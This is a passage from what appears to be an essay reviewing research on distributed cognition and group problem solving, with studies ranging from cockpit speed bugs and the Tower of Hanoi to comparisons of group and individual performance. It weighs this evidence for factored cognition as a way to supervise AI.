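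Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, follows these numbers through the cockpit of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is still time, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a display on the instrument panel. A booklet contains one card for each weight, usually in steps of 2,000 pounds. If the display shows 121,600 pounds, the pilot opens the booklet at the card for 122,000 pounds and puts it where both pilots can see it. Among the speeds on the card are these:

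| Position of slats and flaps | Speed in knots |
|---|---|
| Both retracted | 227 (minimum) |
| Slats extended | 177 (minimum) |
| Slats extended, flaps at 15 degrees | 152 (minimum) |
| Slats extended, flaps at 40 degrees | 128 (landing) |

The pilot then reads out the speeds. Each pilot has an airspeed dial with small movable pointers around the edge, called speed bugs, and slides them to the four speeds. Ten or fifteen minutes later, when the plane starts to slow, neither pilot has to remember that the first number was 227. As the needle approaches the first bug, the pilot who is flying calls for the next setting. The other pilot checks that the speed is right and moves the lever.

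A fifth pointer, orange and built into the dial, shows the target speed for the final approach. Its base happens to be about ten knots wide on the scale. If the needle points at any part of the base, the pilots can see that the plane is within five knots of the target without subtracting. An engineer told Hutchins that the specifications did not give the width of the base. The designers had drawn it so that the pointer would be easy to find without covering too much of the scale.

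At 500 feet above the airfield, the pilot who is not flying calls out something like "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down", meaning the plane is four knots above its target speed and descending at 700 feet per minute. The other pilot can keep looking at the runway and the remaining instruments, because hearing the speed removes the need to read it.

By this stage, the same few numbers are on a card and two dials, and both pilots have heard them spoken and may remember them. During the landing checklist, the pilots compare their bugs with each other's and with the card. The weight printed on the card is a few inches below the display of the actual weight, so the pilots can see at a glance if someone has picked the wrong card.

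Hutchins argues that speed bugs change the pilots' task and leave their memories as they were, so it is a mistake to call the bugs a memory aid, as people usually do. Instead of remembering a number and comparing it with a reading, pilots see whether a needle is near a marker. In his view, the cockpit as a whole does the remembering, and a complete theory of human memory would not explain it. Laboratory experiments on charts and notations have tested more directly how much changing the form of a task helps.

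A set of speed bugs resembles the short note that one worker in a factored system leaves for the next. The crew works out the speeds in a quiet period and marks them on the dial with four bugs, so the numbers are much less likely to be lost in an interruption than if a pilot had to remember them. Four marks are enough because the pilots already know the job. The dial doesn't show which wing position each mark stands for, and the pilots see the regions between the bugs as meaningful only because of their training.

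Hutchins also studied recordings of crews in realistic flight simulators. *Distributed Cognition in an Airline Cockpit* (1996), which he wrote with Tove Klausen, analyses a short stretch of one simulated flight in which the crew asked to climb and the air traffic controller gave permission. It traces the new altitude from the controller's voice to the crew and on to the instruments. Everyone in the cockpit could hear the radio, so the crew members could prepare their part of the climb, or notice a slip, without waiting for a colleague to relay the message. As on the bridge, much of the coordination depended on people receiving information that someone else was going to act on.

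### How a cockpit forgets them

As with de Prony's double calculations, comparing the cockpit's many copies of a speed cannot reveal a mistake at the source. If the weight on the display is wrong, the pilots will choose the wrong card, and the spoken speeds and both sets of speed bugs will all match that card.

In *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, Roth, Mavin and Munro (2015) argue that Hutchins's account also misses the role of bodily habit. They asked pilots to think aloud, recorded discussions after regular simulator assessments, and played recordings of simulator flights back to the pilots who had flown them. They found that much of flying relies on practised sequences of movements, which they call "kinetic melodies".

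The habits are easiest to see in pilots who fly more than one type of aircraft. A situation in one cockpit sometimes triggers movements that belong in another, where the controls and displays are different. The speeds may be visible, but a pilot in the middle of the wrong sequence may not look at them at the right time. Hutchins had been moving in a similar direction. When he later returned to his videos of ships, he worked from the hypothesis, explained in *Robust Embodied Navigation*, that navigation teams cope with disturbances partly because of how navigators use their bodies.

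Pilots who move between aircraft show why it is hard to treat workers as interchangeable. They are fully trained, know the goal and have the relevant numbers in front of them, but they can still bring the wrong habits to the job, and no card or dial records those habits.

### Does the system itself think?

Hutchins treats the navigation team as a computing system and says that the cockpit remembers. His critics disagree about whether this adds anything. Button thinks *Cognition in the Wild* is two books, one that describes navigation, which he admires, and one that applies the language of cognitive science to navigation. He maintains that removing this language would not weaken the description. He also rejects the idea that an individual mind is a kind of computer, so he thinks that extending that idea to a whole team repeats the mistake.

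One can say that the pilots mark the speeds on a dial and look at them later, without saying that the cockpit remembers them. Likewise, writing down a shopping list does not make the paper part of anyone's mind.

The sociologist Bruno Latour makes the opposite complaint in Keller and Bazerman's symposium, that Hutchins does not go far enough. He praises Hutchins for finding in tools and groups everything that psychologists had placed inside individual minds, but objects that Hutchins still writes as though minds and the world were separate.

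Hutchins's definitions answer part of Button's criticism. When Hutchins writes about the cockpit's memory, he means that the crew creates a representation inside the cockpit, saves it and uses it to organise what happens later. A cockpit clearly has a memory in that sense, and it need not be aware of anything. Hutchins also says in the introduction to his book that he makes no special commitment about what kind of computation goes on inside people's heads.

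Hutchins could add that the vocabulary suggests useful questions, such as how long a representation lasts, whether people see or hear it, and how easily an interruption destroys it. A speed marked with a speed bug, for example, lasts longer than one spoken aloud. Button could rightly reply that one can ask all this in plain English. But the dispute has little bearing on factored cognition, because the factored claim is about how much each worker has to know, and Button accepts Hutchins's description of that.

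Latour suggests that a traditional psychologist might accept the whole account for quartermasters, who apply an established routine, but deny that it holds for a scientist producing new knowledge. He answers that historians have found the same pattern in science, where discoveries come from whole communities and their instruments. Even if he is right, this supports only the group and specialist claims, because scientists in a research community read one another's work and spend years learning what the problem is.

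### The missing comparison

None of these studies tested the effect of taking something away from a crew, and comparisons from ordinary work are poor substitutes for that test. *The American Practical Navigator* explains that civilian navigators often take and plot the bearings themselves, with no one to keep a log. The Navy uses one navigator in open water and a team near the shore. But the team has the harder task, so a difference in error rates would be weak evidence about whether dividing the work helped.

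The same problem affects the explanation of how teams catch errors. A recording of a sailor correcting a number he overheard is good evidence that overhearing can catch an error. But it doesn't show how many of those errors the plotter would have found a few seconds later anyway, when the three lines on the chart formed too large a triangle. To find out, a researcher would have to keep the three lines but stop people from hearing one another.

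The crews observed were also all competent, and all reached port. Other crews have had several sources of information and failed to compare them. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket after its satellite receiver lost contact with its antenna and the crew relied on increasingly false positions for more than a day. *On Your Watch: Automation on the Bridge* warns against simply asking why the crew did not cross-check, since that question is much easier to ask once the outcome is known. Still, the case shows that a bridge full of instruments and trained officers does not automatically correct its errors.

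Hutchins documents very well that people can divide a demanding calculation among specialists, some of whom need to think about only a small part of it at any moment. This strongly supports the specialist claim. Real expert work can even contain nearly self-contained subtasks, such as taking a bearing. But the bearing takers worked within earshot of people who had done their job before and who checked what they sent. From these observations alone, we cannot tell how well the team would have navigated if each member had seen only a three-digit number and an instruction.

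## Experiments on charts, notations and other external aids

Hutchins could not remove the speed bugs during a landing to test his claim that they change the pilot's task. In a laboratory, researchers can keep a problem the same and change only its external representation, the information held in physical or visible form, such as a chart, a dial, a note or a table.

### The same puzzle with oranges, rings and coffee

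In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player has to move objects of different sizes from one arrangement to another. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, used three objects, three places to put them and three rules:

1. Move only one object at a time.
2. Move an object only to a place where it will be the largest.
3. Move only the largest object in a place.

Eighteen students each played three versions of the puzzle in random order. Every version had a story about a waitress and a shortest solution of seven moves. In one, the objects were oranges on plates. Nothing physical stopped players from breaking the rules, so the students had to memorise all three. In another, the objects were rings on poles. Players could not take a ring from underneath another, so they could not break the third rule.

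The last version used cups full of coffee. Students could not pick up a cup while another stood on it, and putting a small cup on top of a larger one would spill the coffee. The experimenters therefore told them only the first rule. In every version, students had to recite their rules without a mistake twice before they could start.

Zhang (1991), in *The Interaction of Internal and External Representations in a Problem Solving Task*, gives averages for what appears to be the same experiment:

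| Version | Rules to memorise | Rules built in | Seconds | Moves | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges on plates | 3 | 0 | 131 | 19.7 | 1.4 |
| Rings on poles | 2 | 1 | 83 | 14.0 | 0.61 |
| Cups of coffee | 1 | 2 | 54 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

Students took less than half as long with the coffee as with the oranges and made about a sixth as many errors. Every error broke a rule the students had memorised. The difference between the oranges and the coffee was statistically significant, but the difference between the rings and the coffee was not.

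Zhang and Norman suggest two reasons for the improvement. Players can check a built-in rule by looking, which leaves more of their memory free for planning. The cups also make it easier to see a good strategy: get the smallest cup into its final place first, since a smaller cup can't go on top of a larger one. Players did this in 16 of the 18 coffee games, but in only 11 of the games with oranges and 10 of those with rings. So some of the improvement may have come from seeing the strategy and not from having less to remember.

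In two further experiments, with 24 students each, nobody broke a built-in rule. Students who had to memorise all three rules took 21.5 seconds for each move in the shortest solution, and those with two of the rules built in took 9. Adding a fourth memorised rule reduced unnecessary moves. Students used 1.8 times the minimum number of moves, compared with 2.7 times under three rules. Zhang and Norman argue that students who were busy remembering rules could not plan, so they did better when the extra rule left them fewer moves to choose from.

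Donald Norman writes in *The Power of Representation* that "the power of the unaided mind is highly overrated." He calls an object that people make to hold, display or process information a cognitive artifact, and he distinguishes its effect on the person and object together from its effect on the person alone. Together, the player and the coffee cups solve the puzzle more easily, but the player's own task has changed from checking moves against a list to watching for spills. A packing list likewise does not improve anyone's memory, but someone who has one only has to remember to read it.

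### Why a diagram can beat a description

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, explain how two representations can contain the same information but differ greatly in how much work it takes to use them. They call two representations informationally equivalent if everything in each can be inferred from the other, and computationally equivalent if, in addition, the same inferences are equally quick and easy to draw from both.

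Their main example is a problem with three pulleys and two hanging weights. The first weight is 1 unit, and the solver must find the second weight that balances the system. A rope has the same tension on both sides of a pulley, and a rope that holds up a pulley carries the sum of the two tensions. The rope holding the first weight has a tension of 1, so the rope holding up its pulley has a tension of 2. This second rope runs over another pulley and under a third, so the rope attached to the third pulley carries 4. The second weight hangs from that rope and from the other end of the first rope, so it must weigh 4 + 1 = 5 units.

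A pulley problem described in words is tiresome to follow because the reader has to keep looking back to see which rope is which. Larkin and Simon wrote one as a list of 25 short statements and found that a simple program would have to examine statements 138 times over seven steps to solve it. When they indexed the same facts by their location in a diagram, the program needed almost no search, because each step left it at the rope or pulley it needed next, with at most two neighbouring places to consider.

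The figure of 138 comes from a model that reads through a list in a fixed order, whereas a person might remember where a statement was or skip to it. People also usually replace a bad representation when they can. Everyone Larkin and Simon watched try the problem drew a sketch with pencil and paper.

Drawing a diagram can also reveal facts that the text leaves out. A geometry problem may say only that a line crosses two parallel lines. Drawing the lines creates eight angles and lets people see which ones are equal.

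A diagram doesn't help a reader who lacks the knowledge to use it. An experienced chess player sees at once that a column of the board is open from one side to the other, while a beginner sees only empty squares. Larkin and Simon suspect that physics students refuse to draw diagrams because they have not learned to make inferences from them. A diagram may also group the wrong things. Larkin and Simon stress that a diagram can place related facts side by side, but the person drawing it may not have done so.

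### One multiplication in two notations

Numerals are such familiar external representations that it is easy to overlook how much work they do. Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, break multiplication into five steps. Take the 7 in 73 and the 2 in 27:

1. Find the power of ten for each digit. Both are in the tens column, so the powers are 1 and 1.
2. Add the powers: 1 + 1 = 2.
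3. Find the value of each digit: 7 and 2.
4. Multiply the values: 7 × 2 = 14.
5. Attach the power: 14 × 10² = 1,400.

Three more products, 490, 60 and 21, bring the total to 1,971. In Arabic numerals, the position of a digit shows its power of ten, so a person can do steps 1, 2 and 5 by looking at the columns and writing in the right one. Only steps 3 and 4 depend on memory. The ancient Greeks used one letter for 300 and an unrelated letter for 30, so a person using their notation has to do all five steps mentally.

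Roman numerals have a similar drawback. In LXXIII × XXVII, nothing about the position of L, X and X shows that together they make seven tens. Someone who works symbol by symbol has to multiply each of six symbols by each of five, which makes 30 products instead of four:

| Symbol in XXVII | LXXIII times that symbol | How many times |
|---|---|---|
| X | DCCXXX (730) | 2 |
| V | CCCLXV (365) | 1 |
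| I | LXXIII (73) | 2 |

Adding all five results gives MDCCCCLXXI, or 1,971.

Addition can be easier in the Roman system. To add LXXIII and XXVII, one can pool all the symbols and exchange them for larger ones. Five Is make a V, two Vs make an X, five Xs make an L and two Ls make a C, so the answer is 100. This requires memorising only the exchange rates, not any sums. How good a notation is therefore depends on the job. Romans also had counting boards, on which position marked the power of ten, so they did not have to calculate in the notation they used for records.

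Zhang and Norman analysed the notations and did not time anyone using them, but their five steps show why Arabic numerals suit divided work. Someone can multiply 7 by 2 without knowing that the digits stand for 70 and 20, as long as someone else writes the 14 in the right column. Multiplying two digits is a self-contained subtask, and the columns record the place values.

### Turning a piece to see where it fits

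People also change their surroundings during a task to make thinking easier. In the video game Tetris, players move and turn falling shapes made of four squares to fill complete rows. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, noticed that players turned the pieces more often than they needed to. On average, they turned pieces with four orientations more than the 1.5 times such pieces should need.

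Kirsh and Maglio argue that many of the extra turns are epistemic actions, which people perform to learn something or simplify a mental calculation rather than to bring the piece closer to its destination. A player can turn a piece by 90 degrees on the screen in as little as 100 milliseconds. They estimate that imagining the same turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, although this figure comes from pilot data on three players. Even with another 200 milliseconds for choosing the button, turning the piece is faster than imagining the turn.

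Their best evidence concerns pieces that have only partly come into view. Turning such a piece exposes its hidden squares 150 to 300 milliseconds early. Players did this more often when neither the visible part nor its column was enough to identify the piece. None reported noticing that different pieces start in different columns.

It is less clear that experts rely on such moves. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, recorded 173 games by 59 players at two tournaments and applied five definitions of an epistemic move, of varying strictness. The best players rarely made such moves under any of the five. Under the loosest definitions, the moves became more common as beginners improved, then less common as players improved further. Practice speeds up mental work, so an expert may gain less from testing a piece on the screen.

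Neither study could measure what players intended. A player who moves a piece to the right and then back to the left may be using the wall to count columns, or may have changed their mind. Destefano and colleagues also used a version of the game that showed each piece in full from the start, so players had no hidden squares to uncover. Both studies support the claim that some people think by moving things, but how much this helps seems to depend on their skill.

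This matters for factored cognition because a worker who receives a small part of a problem as written instructions may be unable to experiment with it. For example, a Tetris player who sees only a still picture of the board and has to name the best position for a piece must do all the turning mentally.

### What people forget when something else remembers

In psychology, cognitive offloading means using physical action to reduce mental effort. Risko and Gilbert's review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) covers actions ranging from tilting one's head to read a rotated page to setting a reminder on a phone. Risko and Gilbert argue that people decide when to offload based partly on beliefs about their own memory, and these beliefs can be wrong.

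Offloading can improve immediate performance but weaken later memory. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of Cognitive Offloading*, had people copy a pattern on a screen. Those who could easily look back at the original worked faster but remembered less of it in a later test. People who knew the test was coming could avoid most of this loss, even when they had to rely heavily on the screen. So the loss seems to depend largely on whether people try to learn the material.

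The best-known claim of this kind is the "Google effect", from *Google Effects on Memory* by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011). In one experiment, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save the statements recalled fewer of them afterwards than those who believed it would erase them. In another, people remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement itself.

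The replication record is mixed. In 2018 Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. One of these, by Sparrow and colleagues, had suggested that hard questions make people think of computers, but that result did not replicate. In 2021 Schooler and Storm repeated a different experiment, the one on saving and erasing, and found the effect only among people who had reason to trust that the computer would save their work.

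Newer research covers AI systems that do some of the thinking as well as storing information. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 chatbot users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The groups were small, and the result is unsurprising, since people remember sentences better when they have composed them.

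In a factored system, a worker can safely forget a subtask after handing in the answer, since nobody will ask that worker about it again. Forgetting is a bigger problem for the person who combines the answers. Someone who has stored every intermediate result but remembers none of them may not notice that two of them conflict.

### Who designs the cups?

The coffee version of the puzzle is an encouraging model for divided work. Students followed two rules that nobody had told them, and few could state the rules when Zhang and Norman asked them to afterwards. A good representation can evidently replace some of the understanding a worker would otherwise need.

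But Zhang and Norman had to understand the whole puzzle to choose the cups. In one version, the cups physically enforced a fourth rule, that the largest and smallest objects may not share a plate unless the middle one is there too. They needed to know all four rules to design these cups, which they made from metal cans with tops and bottoms sized so that the largest and smallest would not stack. As with de Prony's ruled sheets, this effort is much more worthwhile when many people reuse the design than when a question comes up only once.

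Users who do not know the rules are also less able to notice a faulty design. If one of the cups had been the wrong size, a student could have made a forbidden move without realising it. A player who had memorised the rules might have noticed the error.

These experiments provide little evidence about chains of workers, because each participant worked alone from start to finish. Students who played the Tower of Hanoi could see the current arrangement and the goal throughout. The best next move depends only on these two things, so a newcomer could take over halfway without notes from the previous player. Most hard problems have a history that their current state does not show, such as which options someone has ruled out and why.

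People who use their own notes also know things that the notes leave out. The person who drew the pulley diagram knows what each line means, and the people who saved trivia statements often remembered which folder to open. Someone else would need that written down, and the writer would have to guess what the reader does not know. To test this, researchers need to interrupt one person partway through a problem and have another continue from what the first left behind, as the later trials with relay players do.

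## Experiments comparing groups with individuals

In the early 1930s the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to students in a social psychology class. Half worked alone and half in groups of four. The groups solved 8 of the 15 puzzles they attempted (53 per cent), while the individuals solved 5 of 63 (8 per cent). Shaw attributed the difference to how group members interact, and social scientists often cited the experiment as evidence that groups solve problems better than individuals.

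### One solver may be enough

Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, calculated how well Shaw's groups would have done if interaction had contributed nothing. A group would then solve a puzzle whenever at least one member could have solved it alone. As in any disjunctive task, its chance of success would be 1 − qⁿ, where q is the chance that one person fails and n is the number of members.

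| Puzzle | Solved alone | Solved in groups | Expected if one solver is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

Lorge and Solomon could reject this explanation for the missionaries puzzle but not for the other two, and even that rejection is doubtful. If one student in ten could solve the missionaries puzzle, a sample of 21 would contain no solver 11 per cent of the time, and a group of four would contain at least one 34 per cent of the time. There were also only five groups. Two of them solved all three puzzles and two solved none, so the result may have depended on who happened to be in which group.

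The groups did better than expected on all three puzzles, by 7 percentage points on the Tower of Hanoi, 14 on the jealous husbands and 60 on the missionaries. Lorge and Solomon tried to explain the difference by supposing that members pool partial solutions. In the jealous husbands puzzle, three couples have to cross a river in a boat that holds three people. Only the husbands can row, and no wife may be with another man unless her husband is there. People first have to realise that the boat should take one couple at a time. After that, the solution is mostly repetition. Thirteen of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong, but none of the five groups did.

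Suppose that 15 per cent of students can manage both stages, 15 per cent only the first, 15 per cent only the second, and 55 per cent neither. A group of four then has a 48 per cent chance of including someone who can do the whole puzzle, and a further 13 per cent chance of including no such person but at least one person for each stage. The total, 61 per cent, is almost exactly what Shaw observed.

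The close match is weak evidence for the model, because Lorge and Solomon chose the percentages to produce it. But the model describes something close to factored work, in which two people who can each do only half of a puzzle solve it together. Lorge and Solomon also proposed measuring the percentages by telling people who had failed the first stage how to do it, then seeing whether they could finish the rest. This would show whether the second stage is a self-contained subtask, at least for people who have already read the puzzle.

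### Problems whose answers are easy to prove

If a group solves a problem only because one member can solve it, the group can match its best member but can't do better. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Patrick Laughlin and colleagues reported a task on which groups do better. The letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order, and solvers try to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible. In each trial, they propose a sum in letters and the experimenter gives the answer in letters. They then guess what one letter stands for and learn whether they are right.

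Suppose a group asks for A + B and the answer is EE. Two different digits add up to at most 17, so a two-digit answer must begin with 1. E is therefore 1 and the sum is 11, so A and B are 2 and 9, 3 and 8, 4 and 7, or 5 and 6, in either order. Someone who missed this can follow the reasoning in a few seconds and then has no reason to disagree.

Good strategies are just as easy to demonstrate, so only one member of the group has to think of one. For example, the digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45, so asking for the sum of all ten letters would reveal which letters stand for 4 and 5.

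Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone, and they proposed more complex equations. Pairs needed more trials than the larger groups, but adding a fourth or fifth member made no difference.

Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, found a similar pattern with 90 students. Groups of three took 6.7 trials on average, compared with 8.5 for the best of three people working alone. Pairs took 8.9, the same as the best of two. Groups of three may have done better partly because they kept better track of what they already knew. Someone who has learned that A + B = F gains nothing by asking for F − B, but 60 per cent of individuals and 53 per cent of pairs wasted a trial this way. Only 20 per cent of the groups of three did, although with only ten of these groups the difference was not quite statistically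 significant.

Everyone in these groups had worked through the same equations and answers. As on a ship's bridge, one member could catch another's mistake because they both knew what had happened so far.

Groups do less well when nobody can prove the right answer. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with sets of four individuals at working out a rule from examples. The groups were as good as the best individual at rejecting implausible rules, but only as good as the second-best at finding correct ones. A wrong rule can fit every example so far, so a member who has the right one may be unable to convince the others.

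The Wason selection task shows how much a convincing argument can help. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, T, 6 and 9. People have to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The right answer is the E and the 9, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 9 would break the rule. Many people choose the E and the 6, but the 6 can't break the rule, since any letter is allowed behind an even number.

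Only about 9 per cent of people solve the task alone. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 75 per cent of small groups solved it after discussion. At the individual rate, even a group of six has only a 43 per cent chance of including a solver, so discussion must have led some groups to an answer that none of their members would have found alone. Later experiments found smaller but still large gains, such as 50 per cent of groups solving the task compared with 9 per cent of individuals.

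People may not need a friendly discussion to get this benefit. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced discussion with auctions in which participants had conflicting interests. Participants still learned about as much as people in ordinary groups, which the researchers attribute to pooled information and feedback on payoffs. This is encouraging for factored cognition because people can communicate much less in an auction than in a conversation.

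An organiser could also split up the card task by giving four people one card each and asking them whether anything on the back could break the rule. Each person could answer easily without seeing the other cards, but to think of asking this question, the organiser must already understand the point that most people miss.

### Brainstorming works better apart

Groups that brainstorm aloud produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately, even when duplicate ideas are counted only once. In 1987 Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe traced most of this loss to production blocking, in which only one person can speak at a time and the others may forget their ideas or stop thinking of new ones while they wait.

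Researchers tested whether waiting to speak reduces the number of ideas people produce. They put people in separate rooms with lights that showed when someone else was talking. People who had to wait their turn produced far fewer ideas, even when they could not hear anyone. Those who were free to ignore the lights did about as well as people who worked alone without them.

Generating ideas is one of the clearest cases in which isolation helps. Someone can think of uses for a brick without knowing what anyone else has suggested, and the only drawback is that people working separately duplicate some ideas. Choosing the best idea or combining several into a plan is a different task, and a longer list does not make it easier.

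### Assigning students to rooms

Shaw's puzzles, letter codes and brainstorming differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how complexity affects groups. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by varying the complexity of a single task. Participants assigned students to rooms. Each student had a score for each room, and participants tried to maximize the total score while obeying constraints such as "C and F can't live in the same room".

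An easy version had six students, four rooms and two constraints, while a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 constraints. Almaatouq and colleagues ranked the versions by how much work a standard computer program had to do to find the best solution. People's performance matched this ranking. From the simplest version to the most complex, average scores fell from about 95 to 85 per cent of the maximum, and the time taken rose from about two minutes to six.

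In the first phase of the experiment, 1,200 people each solved five room problems alone to measure their skill. Later, 828 of them returned for five more problems at five levels of complexity, with up to ten minutes for each. Almaatouq and colleagues randomly assigned 237 of them to work alone and 591 to work in groups of three. Group members could send each other text messages and could all move students at the same time.

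Almaatouq and colleagues formed nominal groups of three people who had worked alone. From each group they selected one person at random, and also the person with the highest scores, the fastest times or the greatest efficiency in the first phase. Selecting people by past performance avoids the hindsight in the usual best-member baseline, which picks the best person after the results are known.

| Measure | How groups of three compared |
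|---|---|
| Solution quality | Better than the random, fastest and most efficient individuals, but slightly worse than the highest-scoring one |
| Speed | On complex tasks, faster than the random and highest-scoring individuals; on the most complex, as fast as the fastest |
| Efficiency (score divided by time) | Much worse than the selected individuals on simple tasks, but better than all of them on the most complex |

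Efficiency here is the score divided by the elapsed time, regardless of how many people worked. Suppose a group of three scores 84 per cent in five minutes and the best individual scores 86 per cent in six. The group scores 16.8 points a minute and the individual 14.3. But the group used 15 minutes of working time in total, so it scored only 5.6 points per minute of work. The group is therefore better for an employer who needs a good plan quickly, but not for one who pays by the hour.

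The software recorded the time of every move, so Almaatouq and colleagues could measure where groups gained and lost time. Groups reached a first solution faster than individuals at every level of complexity, and reached their best one faster on complex tasks. But they then spent longer trying alternatives and deciding to submit. These delays were about the same for simple and complex tasks, whereas the time saved in finding a good solution grew with complexity. This fits the theory of process loss, in that working together caused a roughly fixed delay and was worthwhile only on harder problems.

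Groups also tried more solutions than individuals and explored a wider range of them, but their best solution was no better than that of the highest-scoring individual. Groups failed to submit their best solution 14 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for that individual. A button that saved the best solution so far might have prevented some of these failures.

The experiment can't show whether the groups saved time by dividing the work. The records contain some evidence that they did, but members may also have taken turns, with one person acting while the others planned, or groups may have been more willing to accept a solution that was good enough.

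### Twenty tasks in one experiment

Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers saw so much process loss because they gave groups simple tasks. That explanation might have settled the matter if the room problem were typical. *The Task Space*, published in March 2026, tested whether it was by running the same comparison on 20 very different tasks, including the room problem.

To choose the tasks, Hu and colleagues collected 102 from published research and described each one by 24 features from five older classification schemes. One feature is whether "it is efficient and useful" for members to work on separate parts. A panel of 121 trained online workers rated the tasks on 23 of the features, with an average of about 23 ratings for each task, and the researchers rated the remaining feature. Averaging the ratings gives each task 24 numbers between 0 and 1, which researchers can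 use like map coordinates to measure how similar any two tasks are.

Each person or group worked on a series of five tasks, with a practice round and then a simple, a medium and a complex version of each. The 1,231 participants worked as 193 individuals, 134 groups of three and 106 groups of six. Each combination of group task, complexity level and group size counts as one condition, for a total of 120.

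Groups beat the average member of a nominal group on 19 of the 20 tasks and in 93 per cent of conditions. They beat the best member on only five tasks and in 26 per cent of conditions. So if quality is all that matters, an organisation that can identify its best person will usually do better by giving that person the task.

Groups ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60 per cent better, largely because the tasks differed. Groups did especially well at unscrambling words and at making words from a list of letters. They had no advantage even over an average individual at judging which way dots were moving or at playing Whac-a-Mole. On the room problem, groups beat the average individual but not the best one.

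Complexity did not have a consistent effect either. The groups' advantage over the average individual grew with complexity on the room problem, as Almaatouq and colleagues had found, but shrank on Whac-a-Mole. A researcher who tested only one task could have drawn a conclusion that the other contradicts.

Even the brainstorming results depend on what the groups are compared with. In *The Task Space*, groups that had to think of ways to categorize food produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Suppose the best of three individuals has 10 ideas and the others have 8 and 7, with five duplicates among them. Their pooled list contains 20 ideas, while a group that produces 1.6 times as many as the best individual has only 16. This result is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that people produce more ideas when they work apart.

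### Which features predicted the advantage

Hu and colleagues trained a statistical model on 15 of the tasks and used it to predict how groups would do on the other five. The model's inputs were the 24 features of each task, its complexity and the size of the group. They measured a group's advantage as its score divided by the individual's, so 1.6 means the group scored 60 per cent higher.

When groups were compared with the best individual, the model's typical error on the new tasks was 0.28. A model that used only a task's category in a widely used older scheme had a typical error of 0.37, no better than predicting the average every time. When groups were compared with the average individual, the errors were 0.58 for the first model and 0.77 for the second. In both comparisons, the features reduced the error by about a quarter.

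That is a real improvement, but the predictions are still rough. If the model predicts that a group will equal the best individual, the group could easily do 28 per cent better or worse. The test also covered only five tasks. Hu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling results from those five, so their margins of error don't show how well the model would predict results on other tasks.

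To find out which features mattered, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. The most important feature was whether a task has an answer that people can show to be correct. It accounted for about 20 per cent of the model's error in comparisons with the best individual and about 15 per cent in comparisons with the average one. Creativity was second, at just over 10 per cent in both comparisons. Groups had a larger advantage on tasks that scored high on either feature.

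How a group combines its members' contributions also seems to matter. Making words from letters and writing advertisements are both creative tasks, but groups beat the best individual only at making words. Members can add their words to a common list because anyone can check whether a word is real. Groups writing advertisements spend their time in discussion because nobody can be sure which advertisement will attract more customers. Groups did particularly badly on a moral dilemma, perhaps for the same reason.

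Divisibility was the third most important feature in comparisons with the best individual, at about 5 per cent. Groups did better on tasks that raters thought people could usefully split up, which supports the specialist claim. Divisibility's small share is only weak evidence against dividing work, because the groups decided for themselves whether and how to do it. Hu and colleagues also did not change one feature while keeping the others the same, so groups may have done better on these tasks because of something else that tends to accompany divisibility.

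Groups have the smallest advantage over individuals when they can't tell whether an answer is right. This is a problem for factored cognition, because Christiano and colleagues wanted a way to supervise AI on tasks that people find too complicated to judge. Supporters could reply that dividing a hard question is meant to produce small ones whose answers people can check. That might work, but nobody in these experiments tried dividing questions this way.

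### Everyone could see the whole problem

The students who solved Shaw's puzzles in groups all knew the whole puzzle, and Moshman and Geil's groups discussed all four cards. In the room experiment, any member could move any student. *The Task Space* varied the task, its complexity and the number of people working together, but not how much of the task each member could see. Any gain in these experiments came from interaction among people who shared a problem, so it supports the group claim and sometimes the specialist claim. It is not evidence that the same people could have succeeded if each had worked on an isolated piece.

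Some of the gains would probably remain if the group's members worked separately. If a group succeeds only because one member can solve the puzzle, an organiser can give the whole puzzle to four people in separate rooms and check their answers. But each person needs the whole puzzle, so the work is repeated rather than divided.

Splitting the hard version of the room problem among isolated workers could leave most of its constraints spanning more than one worker's piece. Suppose each of its 18 constraints concerns two students, and an organiser randomly divides the 18 students equally among three workers. Any two students have a 5 in 17 chance of going to the same worker, so on average only about five constraints would fall within one worker's piece, and the other 13 would link students assigned to different workers. The organiser could do better by keeping closely linked students together,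 but would have to study all the constraints first. Almaatouq and colleagues' groups didn't need anyone to do this, because whoever noticed two students in the wrong rooms could move one of them.

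## Experiments on pooling facts that only one member holds

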